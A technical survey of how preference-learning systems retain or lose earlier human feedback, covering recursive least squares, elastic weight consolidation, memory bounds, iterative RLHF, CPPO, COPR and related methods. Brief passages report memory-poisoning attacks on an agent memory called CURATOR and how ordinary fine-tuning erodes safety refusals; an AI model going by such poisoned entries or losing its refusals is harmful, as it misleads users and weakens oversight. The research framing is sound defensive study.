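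When ratings contradict each other, recursive least squares with equal weighting settles on a compromise. Peng and Vidal give an example with a single feature. A draft with 2 units of the feature is rated 4, which implies a weight of 2, and a draft with 1 unit is rated 1, which implies a weight of 1. A learner that fits the ratings in turn keeps switching between 2 and 1, whereas recursive least squares settles on 1.8. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, and the drafts keep varying in every feature, its weights converge to the true ones. But if the two ratings reflect different values, 1.8 may describe neither. *Recursive Least Squares for Training and Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses a version with a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the old matrix at each step. This brings back the fading average.

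This method can require a lot of storage. H is symmetric, so a model with 1,000 weights needs 500,500 numbers for H and another 1,000 for q, however many ratings it has processed. With a billion weights, H would fill about two million terabytes. Treating each layer of a network separately reduces this by a factor equal to the number of layers, according to Peng and Vidal, but loses information about how the layers relate to each other. The features also have to stay the same, because if later training changes how a network represents care, the old sums refer to features that no longer exist.

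Deleting the ratings does not guarantee privacy either. After one rating, anyone who sees H and q can work out the draft's features and the rating, except that the signs of the features and the rating may all be reversed together.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It keeps the old weights and one number Fᵢ per weight, which measures how strongly the earlier data depended on that weight. On a new batch the learner minimises

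loss on the new batch + ½ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²,

usually with an adjustable factor in front of the penalty. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, describe the stored numbers as a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a parameter. For a linear model with errors of unit variance, the Fisher information is the matrix H. Elastic weight consolidation therefore amounts to recursive least squares with everything off the diagonal of H thrown away.

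This does no harm in the example. After batch A, the only nonzero entry in H is on the diagonal, so the learner holds the weight for speed at 1, changes the weight for care, and reaches (1, 1). But suppose another user cares only about speed, with true weights (2, 0), and batch B comes first.

| Method | Weights after B | Weights after A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fitting | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (1, 1) | (1.67, 1) |
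| Recursive least squares | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Batch B showed only that the two weights add up to 2. Recursive least squares keeps that fact in the off-diagonal entries, so when A raises the weight for speed, it lowers the weight for care to match. Elastic weight consolidation records that both weights mattered but not that only their sum did, so it penalizes changes to either one and ends with the wrong score for both drafts. Similarly, Hidekel and Raviv argue that a penalty on a neural network's individual parameters can miss interference between its outputs.

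*Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (2022) derives the version with the full matrix and proves that its penalty can replace the quadratic approximation of the old losses if the learner has trained fully on every earlier task. The approximation is exact for a linear model with squared error, but for a neural network it holds only near the old weights, so the matrix may misrepresent the old losses once training has moved the weights far away.

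In practice, the individual numbers Fᵢ may not help much. Levinstein and colleagues cite experiments in which a uniform penalty often did about as well. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) works out when a uniform penalty remains the best choice in a linear model.

### How much any learner has to remember

For linear models, no summary can be as exact as recursive least squares and much smaller. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and the first batch contains 500 independent ratings, so many weight vectors still fit. If two different first batches leave different sets of possible weight vectors, some second batch fits exactly one vector in each set, and those two vectors differ. The learner must then give different answers after the same second batch, so its stored state must already differ after the first. The state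 therefore has to identify the set, which takes about 250,000 numbers at any given precision. Recursive least squares keeps twice as many. Elastic weight consolidation keeps 2,000, so it can't be exact on every sequence.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove a much more general result. Their optimal learner must, after every batch, meet some standard on all the batches so far, such as predicting every rating to within a fixed tolerance. They show that it needs what they call perfect memory, which means that one could recover from its stored state at least one representative of every group of equally good hypotheses that the batches haven't yet ruled out. This doesn't always require storing the data, since the matrix and vector of recursive least squares are enough if the standard is a perfect fit and some set of weights meets it. With a tolerance, they may not be enough. For example, two drafts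 that each have one unit of a single feature give the same matrix and vector whether their ratings are 0 and 2 or both 1. But with a tolerance of 1, the first pair of ratings allows only a weight of 1, while the second allows any weight from 0 to 2. The theorem's main assumption is that for every hypothesis, some sequence of batches would rule out everything except that hypothesis and its equivalents. A learner that had lost track of whether a hypothesis was still possible could then fail when later batches ruled out all the others.

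The definition requires a learner to succeed on every sequence of permitted batches, but under that assumption some sequences are inconsistent, so no learner can succeed on them. The theorem makes better sense for a learner that must also recognise when no hypothesis fits all the batches. This problem doesn't affect the argument about 250,000 numbers, because a single set of weights fits both batches in every case it uses.

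Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes (shapes with flat sides), so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They give linear models with a fixed tolerance as an example. But a learner that keeps all its ratings as a list of inequalities can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. The hardness must therefore depend on how the learner represents the solutions, and it isn't a reason to think that linear reward models are intractable. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that methods which store or reconstruct old examples should be more reliable than penalties, and they cite several experimental comparisons that found this.

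Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, allow the learner some error. The learner goes through k batches in order and may draw any number of examples from each before moving on. Some hypothesis fits all the batches perfectly. At the end, with 99% probability, the learner must have an error rate of at most ε on every batch. Let b be the number of bits in one example, and let d now be the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of hypotheses is. Chen and colleagues construct sets of hypotheses for which any learner that goes through the batches once needs memory proportional to kdb/ε. A single hypothesis takes about db bits to write down. With 100 batches and an error rate of 1%, the learner therefore needs on the order of 10,000 times as much memory as it takes to store one hypothesis.

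A simplified version of the construction shows what the learner needs memory for. In each of the first k batches, the user approves of a few tasks of one kind. At that point, a learner could predict approval of everything. The last batch contains only disapprovals, covering a very large number of tasks of one of those kinds. The learner now has to pick out the few tasks of that kind that the user approved of earlier. It couldn't know which kind the last batch would cover, so it had to remember the approved tasks of every kind. Listing the disapproved tasks instead would take at least as much space.

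The theorem shows that some sets of hypotheses are like this, but not that all are. Recursive least squares needs no more memory for a million batches than for two. The bound therefore doesn't apply if a developer can describe a user's values with a fixed list of features, but it may apply if the developer has to allow for arbitrary exceptions.

Making several passes over the same batches sharply reduces the memory needed. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' method needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) times db bits, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of c. For 100 batches and a 1% error rate, (k/ε)^(2/c) is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. Each pass concentrates on examples that earlier attempts got wrong, and the method finally combines the attempts by a weighted vote. To make these repeated passes, the developer has to keep the old feedback or get the users to give it again.

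The vote also makes values harder to identify, because a combination of several hypotheses can predict a user's ratings well without being one of the hypotheses in the set. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that must end with a single hypothesis from the set still needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits of memory in the worst case. With a million batches, a 1% error rate and 16 passes, the voting method needs about 10db bits, while the learner that must end with a single hypothesis needs about 24,000db.

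## Language models trained on successive rounds of human feedback

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in repeated rounds of four steps each. Old evidence can disappear in more places in this process than in a linear reward model, which can lose it only from its weights.

1. The current model writes answers to a set of prompts, and people pick the better of each pair.
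2. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons.
3. The developer trains the language model, known as the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. The new policy writes the answers that people will compare in the next round.

In the third step, the developer usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

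One round of human feedback is rarely enough. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the first reward model is trained only on the initial policy's mediocre answers, so its scores become unreliable as the answers improve. Developers then collect comparisons of the newer answers, and in each round there are four ways to lose what the previous rounds established.

| Place | How earlier evidence can disappear |
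|---|---|
| Comparisons | The developer deletes them or leaves them out of training |
| Reward model | Fitting new comparisons changes the scores of old answers |
| Policy | Training on new prompts changes the answers to old ones |
| Samples | People judge only what the current policy writes |

The factor in the last row affects whether evidence recurs. If a policy stops writing a certain kind of answer, people no longer compare such answers, so evidence about them doesn't recur.

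### How Llama 2 got worse at rhyming

Meta ran into this problem while training the chat models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how annotators compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers in weekly batches. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from open sources, at first to get the reward models started. It kept them because they did no visible harm and might help the models generalise.

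The policy went through five versions. Up to the fourth, Meta trained it by rejection sampling. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on whichever answer the reward model scored highest. At first Meta used only the best answers from the previous round, so version 3 learned only from version 2's answers. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. From then on, Meta also included the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

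The rhymes were most likely lost in the samples used to train version 3. If version 2 wrote few good poems, version 3 had few to learn from, however highly the reward model would have scored them. Overwritten weights are probably not the explanation, because Touvron and colleagues mention that each new version was trained from the base model, so version 3 had no version 2 weights to overwrite. The reward models' training data also still included the old comparisons.

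The policy lost a skill, but the record of what people wanted stayed intact. For a system that is supposed to learn values, losing a skill is less serious than losing the record, because the developers could use the record to restore the skill. The evidence that this fix worked is weak, though, because the developers found the fault by reading outputs and changed the training algorithm at about the same time, adding a further stage of reinforcement learning after version 4.

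### Training afresh on all the comparisons

A year earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had described a more thorough approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had their best policy write new answers, mixed comparisons of those answers with the existing comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They stress that they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one. This is the full-record learner of the earlier sections, since every round can use everything people have reported.

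The samples could still have become too narrow, because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by having people compare answers from several policies at once, including snapshots from earlier rounds.

To check that the benefit didn't come from extra data alone, they ran two training processes with equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of collection, and the other used about 15,000 from each of three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. However, the latest comparisons were the hardest to learn from. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the first stage but only 67% from the last, because the answers had become better and harder to tell apart.

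In another experiment, they trained some reward models only on comparisons about helpfulness and others only on comparisons about harmlessness. Each kind did much worse than chance on the comparisons it hadn't seen. A reward model that loses all its evidence about harmlessness may therefore prefer the harmful answer rather than become neutral, because people usually preferred the more compliant answer in the remaining data.

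Keeping all the earlier feedback can't supply evidence that nobody collected. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful answer of each pair so that the developers could explore the model's weaknesses. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a dangerous request would look like.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) develops a theory of this kind of training, in which each round's policies depend on all the comparisons so far. Developers' practice may well have changed since these accounts. Retraining on all the feedback is expensive, and it is impossible for a developer who has promised to delete users' feedback, so researchers have looked for methods that need less of it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, summarises these methods in one formula: a loss for the current preferences, plus a penalty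 for departing from earlier policies, minus an optional term for memory of old feedback.

### CPPO: a penalty on change

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, assume that the developer has no old data at all. Their method modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Leaving out a term that trains the estimate of expected reward, the learner maximises the average, over the answers y it writes, of

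a(y) · G(y) − k(y) · (log π(y) − log π_old(y))².

Here G(y) is PPO's usual objective, which raises the probability of answers that score better than expected. The squared term penalises any change in the answer's probability since the previous task. The weights a and k depend on how probable the answer is and how well it scores.

| Answer | Weight on learning, a | Weight on keeping, k |
|---|---|---|
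| Probable, high reward | raised | raised |
| Probable, low reward | raised | lowered |
| Improbable, high reward | raised | lowered |
| Improbable, low reward | lowered | lowered |
| Anything in between | unchanged | unchanged |

The policy therefore keeps good habits and can lose bad ones, but the current reward model determines which habits are good. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that this model, after training on new comparisons, still scores old answers about as it did before. Their measurements suggest that this is only roughly true. After the second task, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons from the first had fallen from 74.4% to 72.0% with a penalty that protected its important weights, and to 69.7% without the penalty.

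In the main experiment, a small language model learned to summarise Reddit posts. The first task covered posts about relationships, and the second covered 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries. Forgetting is the drop in the score on relationship posts after the second task.

| Method | Keeps old data | Forgetting | Final score on all posts |
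|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one task after the other | no | 0.144 | 2.50 |
| PPO with a protected reward model | no | 0.080 | 2.61 |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | no | 0.040 | 2.80 |
| Retraining on both tasks | yes | 0.061 | 2.67 |
| CPPO with learned weights | no | −0.161 | 3.21 |

The negative number means that CPPO got better at the first task while learning the second. It also beat retraining on all the data, but this doesn't show that old data are unnecessary, because CPPO was already well ahead after the first task (3.18 against 2.63), before there was anything to forget. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage over retraining to the instability of ordinary PPO.

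The reward model's scores also don't quite measure what people want. Summaries written by humans scored 2.90, below CPPO's 3.21. When people rated summaries of 100 posts in a separate test with larger models, the average ratings were 4.90 for the human summaries, 4.73 for CPPO's and 4.37 for ordinary PPO's. CPPO was a real improvement on PPO, but only the reward model rated its summaries above the human ones. The case for CPPO rests on such measurements, not on a proof that training converges to anyone's preferences.

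### COPR: stored targets

A penalty on change protects whatever the old policy did, right or wrong. Another option is to store what the policy should have done. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, start from a known formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. If the reference model is the policy from the round before, the best policy in round t is

π_t(y|x) = π_{t−1}(y|x) exp(r_t(x, y)/β) / Z_t(x),

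where Z_t(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a developer applies the formula in March with reward r₁, then applies it to the resulting policy in June with reward r₂, the final policy is proportional to π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β). The rewards add up, in either order. An ideal policy would therefore encode the sum of all the rewards it had been trained on, and the developer could delete the comparisons and both reward models without losing that sum.

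The total can be misleading if the rounds repeat each other. Take the user who picks the careful draft over the fast one 60% of the time, and suppose β is 1 and the policy starts out writing both equally often. After one round, the policy writes the careful draft 60% of the time. After ten rounds with the same preference, the odds of a careful draft are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, and the policy writes it 98% of the time. The drafts are still ranked correctly, but these odds greatly overstate the strength of the preference, and people rarely get to judge a fast draft again.

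Real training also differs from the formula. A reward model trained only on June's comparisons still scores every draft, including kinds that only March's comparisons covered, and those scores enter the total. Training in June uses only June's prompts, but it changes weights that also determine the language model's answers to March's prompts.

COPR tries to prevent this drift by keeping a small store of old examples, each a prompt with a set of ranked answers. The method uses only the answers' probabilities relative to each other, so the unknown Z_t(x) cancels. It uses the formula to calculate what these relative probabilities should be, trains the policy towards them, and stores them with the example. Later rounds compare the logarithms of the policy's relative probabilities with those of the stored ones. If the average squared difference for an old task rises above its value at the start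 of the round, training puts more weight on that task until the difference comes down.

The targets contain less information about the person than the comparisons could provide. With two answers, COPR assigns the better one a reward of ρ and the worse one −ρ, where ρ is a random number between 0 and 1 with an average of one third. If β is 1, ρ is one third and the answers were equally likely before, the target probability for the better answer is 66%. The calculation is the same whether the user would pick that answer 60% or 99% of the time. Even perfect retention would therefore preserve the order of the answers but not the differences in reward that choice frequencies can reveal.

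An earlier version, *COPR* (2024), claims a "formal proof for the learnability" of the method. The theorem states that a policy with the right relative probabilities for every set of possible answers must be the ideal policy. This follows because the probabilities add up to 1, so the ratios determine each of them. The theorem assumes that training has already matched the ratios and that the ideal policy reflects the right reward, so it doesn't prove that the method converges to the person's preferences. In practice, training uses only a few answers to each prompt. A ratio of 3 to 1 fits probabilities of 60% and 20%, but also 0.03% and 0.01%, in which case the policy almost always produces some other answer. COPR therefore also trains directly on the best answer in each set.

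Zhang, Gui and colleagues tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, which learned to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each task had its own automatic judge, which gave scores from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the average change in the model's scores on earlier tasks since it learned them.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Change on earlier tasks |
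|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers, task by task | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | −0.043 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | −0.031 |
| Direct preference optimisation, replaying 5% of old data | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | −0.019 |
| RLHF retrained on everything | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | – |

COPR performed nearly as well as retraining on all the data. CPPO did much worse here than on its own test, which Zhang, Gui and colleagues attribute to its reward model, which handles a new subject better than a new kind of task. When they removed COPR's constraints, the change in performance on earlier tasks worsened to −0.056. Replacing the constraints with ordinary replay gave −0.025.

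A small loss on earlier tasks can also mean that the model had learned little from them. RRHF with replay, for example, lost only 0.011 but finished behind COPR on all three tasks.

Replay can cause its own problem when the loss function has no minimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is −log σ(βh), where h is how much the policy has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer relative to the reference model. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so each replay of an old comparison raises h further. In the same experiments, DPO with replay wrote much more repetitive text than COPR. On a measure of how many different word pairs a text contains, DPO with replay scored 0.42, compared with 0.66 for COPR and 0.69 for human text.

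### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines replay with a summary of earlier changes to the model's weights. After each task, the method moves a random 20% of the new data into a store of fixed size, discarding the oldest examples when the store is full. It multiplies the DPO loss of each comparison by (1 − σ(βh))². This factor is 0.014 for a comparison that the model has learned well (βh = 2), 0.25 for one with βh = 0, and close to 1 for one that the model gets badly wrong. Replayed comparisons that the model still gets right therefore affect training much less.

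The method then discards the smallest components of the change that training made to the weights, treating them as noise. It splits the rest into a part that lies along the changes from earlier tasks and a part perpendicular to them. It halves the first part, leaves the second unchanged, and stores the result for use in later rounds.

In the linear model of speed and care, the weights after March were (1, 0), and fitting June's rating added (0.5, 0.5). The filter halves the part of this change along March's direction, (0.5, 0), which gives weights of (1.25, 0.5). The error on March's draft falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the model no longer fits June's rating exactly. The true weights, (1, 1), would have fitted both. The filter reduces old errors by adding new ones because, unlike the matrix in recursive least squares, it doesn't record which combinations of weights would fit all the ratings.

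Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They measured performance from 0 to 100 by averaging two measures of overlap with reference answers and scores from another language model. With their method, performance on earlier tasks rose by 0.9 points, while it fell by 4.5 with ordinary replay, 8.4 with CPPO and 13.4 with plain training in sequence. The final average was 37.7, against 38.0 for a model trained on all six tasks together. The result was less consistent on another base model, Mistral, where the scores from the judging model fell by 1.7 points on earlier tasks. Li and colleagues measure retention and don't claim convergence. A store that drops its oldest examples will eventually contain nothing from the first task if there are enough tasks.

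The amount of protection needed depends on the feedback. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, applied DPO to one goal and then another, without old data or special protection, starting each round from the policy produced by the previous one. They measured the percentage of comparisons on which training had widened the gap in favour of the preferred answer, relative to the original model. A value of 50% means no net effect.

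| Dataset | Order of training | First goal, after round 1 | First goal, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
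| UltraFeedback | follows instructions, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honest, then follows instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The improvement on UltraFeedback probably comes more from the data than from the model's memory. Training on instruction-following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%, so the two sets of comparisons mostly reward the same answers. The second round repeated much of the evidence from the first, as a recurring stream would. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, training for harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%.

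Bhandari and colleagues also looked for a direct conflict between the goals. In every case, the changes for the second goal were almost exactly perpendicular to those for the first. In the linear model, perpendicular changes would have caused no forgetting, so some of it must have arisen less directly, perhaps as the policy drifted away from data no longer used in training. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the small set of added weights they trained.

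Learning from ordinary conversations shows the same dependence on compatible goals. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained continuously on 1,500 interactions with a user whose three preferences appeared one after another, for 500 interactions each. The model kept following the earlier preferences strongly as it learned the later ones. But the experimenters had chosen preferences that could all be satisfied at once, and they measured the model's behaviour, not whether it had identified the user's values.

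### Keeping feedback outside the model

A developer can leave the weights unchanged and have the system store what it learns as text in an external memory, then retrieve the relevant entries for each new request. If the memory keeps everything, information is lost only through poor retrieval, but if space is limited, the system needs a rule for what to delete.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, propose such a rule for agents that run on phones and robots. Their system, CURATOR, stores lessons from completed tasks, not human judgements, but the same rule could govern a memory of feedback. It gives each entry m the score

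(V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m),

where V is the entry's estimated value, H its estimated harm, λ the weight on harm and b its size in bytes. The system keeps the entries with the highest scores until the memory is full. The value is the product of three numbers: how likely the system is to retrieve the entry, given recent requests; how much the entry helps when retrieved; and how far the system has compressed it. The harm is higher for very specific entries about unusual situations and for entries from doubtful sources.

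In tests on changing tasks, CURATOR reduced the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes and kept 97% of the accuracy of a system that stored everything. Attackers who planted false entries never succeeded against CURATOR, but they succeeded 75% of the time against an uncurated memory that favoured recent entries and every time against one that searched everything it had stored.

For human values, the same rule could delete the wrong entries. Suppose two entries have the same size, compression and harm. One records that the user likes short emails, and has a 20% chance of retrieval and a benefit of 0.05. The other records what to do in a medical emergency, and has a 0.1% chance of retrieval and a benefit of 1. Multiplying chance by benefit gives 0.01 for the email entry and 0.001 for the emergency entry, so the system deletes the emergency entry first. The harm term makes this worse because it counts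 against entries about unusual situations.

CURATOR's estimate of helpfulness needs no human ratings, because it measures how much an entry makes the agent's repeated answers agree with each other. An entry that led the agent to misjudge its user in the same way every time would therefore also score well. The defence against attackers gives little trust to entries that look like instructions and that nothing has reinforced. A wish that a user states only once could fit that description, so a developer would have to mark the user's own words as trustworthy to prevent this.

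Wu and colleagues note that keeping the highest-scoring entries achieves close to the greatest total value that fits in the memory. This guarantee applies to estimated values, so it doesn't ensure that the memory keeps what is needed to identify the user's preferences. In the jobs example, no learner that kept only its latest guess and a fixed number of reports could always succeed, whatever rule it used to choose the reports. An assistant that can ask questions can do better than that learner. When it deletes the emergency instruction, it could keep a few bytes recording that such an instruction existed, and ask the user to repeat it.

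## How much earlier training survives in a fine-tuned language model

When a language model does worse on an old task after learning a new one, the later training may have destroyed what earlier feedback taught, or the model may still contain the lesson but no longer act on it. If the lesson is gone, the user has to teach it again, but if it is only hidden, a short reminder may bring it back.

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely.

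### Learning from the model's own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Harder training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Reinforcement learning left performance on the unrelated tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered it substantially, especially after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

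The reinforcement learning included no penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose an assistant writes 60% fast drafts, 30% careful drafts in plain prose and 10% careful drafts with footnotes. Its three-to-one preference for plain prose comes from feedback in March. In June the developer gives a reward of 1 for any careful draft and 0 for any fast one. Reinforcement learning ideally raises both kinds of careful draft in proportion, to 75% and 25%. If the developer instead trains the assistant to imitate an expert who always uses footnotes, the assistant ends up always using them too. Both assistants earn the full reward, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning still prefers plain prose.

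The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all policies with full reward, the one that keeps the old proportions has the smallest KL divergence from the old policy. They also prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest full-reward policy the model can represent.

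Researchers trained a small network to name any digit of the same parity as the one in a picture, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. When they chose the supervised answers to keep this divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. In the language models they tested, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

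*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between the two methods in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the two largest, in percentage points. The loss is averaged over other tasks, including two safety tests, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
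|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training also improved the models' instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain part of the extra loss. But that can't explain the arithmetic results, where reinforcement learning produced much larger gains without reducing performance on other tasks.

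Chen and colleagues then tested why reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm that didn't compare answers within a group learned less but still forgot much less than supervised training. They conclude that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on answers the current model has just written. Supervised training could come close to this if the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and then imitated the correct ones.

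Chen and colleagues found that training a model to imitate its own correct answers, all written before training began, still caused severe forgetting. This counts against the simplest version of Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because those answers are samples from the policy that their theorem identifies as the closest. But the samples are finite, and repeated training on them probably pulls the model towards their exact wording. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and forgetting, though pooling models and tasks with very different typical divergences may have weakened it.

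In their explanation, the model's answers form two hills of probability, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation penalises the model for giving a teacher's answers too little probability, so the model takes probability from the old hill to cover the new answers. Reinforcement learning can move the new hill towards the reward and leave the old one in place. In a simulation with two bell curves, imitation reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while the counterpart of reinforcement learning left it largely intact. With only one curve, both methods lost much more overlap, 0.64 for imitation and 0.70 for the counterpart of reinforcement learning. In the two-curve simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

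In both studies, the rewards for the language models came from automatic checks of the answers, not from people. Training on a model's own answers may also protect earlier lessons from human feedback, but it can keep a system that is still learning what people value from discovering more. If the assistant never writes footnotes, it may never find out that the user would have liked them. This kind of training also preserves the three-to-one preference for plain prose whether or not March's feedback was right.

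### Preparing a model for later training

A company that fine-tunes a model may not be the one that collected the earlier feedback, and may take no trouble to protect it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the first round of training instead of the later ones. Their learner looks for a policy π that maximises

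min E_Q[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the minimum is over all policies Q whose average KL divergence from π is at most ρ. In other words, the learner judges a policy by the worst reward that moderate later training could leave it with.

One can solve the inner minimum exactly. In practice, the learner replaces the average reward with

−λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)],

where a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one assistant earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 0.85. The first has the higher average, 0.9. But later training with a KL divergence of only 0.15 could raise its share of bad answers from 10% to 30% and lower its average to 0.7. The second assistant has no bad answers for such training to amplify. With λ = 0.2, the formula scores the first assistant at 0.45 and the second at 0.85. With λ = 10, the first scores 0.895 and wins.

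In one test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. They compared their method with GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm it modifies.

| First round of training | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| Robust, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
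| Robust, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| Robust, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The first two columns of scores show that a test before fine-tuning isn't enough to predict how much a model will lose, since models that all scored 73% lost between 8.5 and 30.7 points. The robust model learned programming about as well as the others, so it didn't keep its mathematical ability simply by resisting change. Sabbaghi and colleagues also derive a rule that λ should grow in proportion to the spread of the rewards, and the best λ agrees with it.

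The robust method had a similar advantage for safety training. Models trained with it to refuse harmful requests refused more of them after later fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics than models trained without it. The method slowed the loss of refusals but didn't stop it. Adding replay data equal to 5% of the safety training data, with newly written answers, helped further.

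Sabbaghi and colleagues chose ρ by checking how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model before its general helpfulness collapses. That makes sense for one later round of training. Continual learning has no final round, and many small moves can add up to a large one, so no fixed ρ covers all future training. The developer could repeat the robust training after every few rounds, but would need the old prompts and reward. If that reward was wrong about what the user values, the method would preserve that error too.

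It isn't clear how much larger models help preserve earlier training. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off for supervised training did not improve as models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They leave open whether this result holds for today's leading models, which are far more capable than any in either study.

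### Harmless data and lost refusals

A developer can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some kinds of harm than for others. Poorly chosen training settings could make the decline worse.

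*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations that researchers have since proposed. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small part of the weights. The model may revert towards its original training, which used far more data. The new data may also resemble the safety examples or have features that override them.

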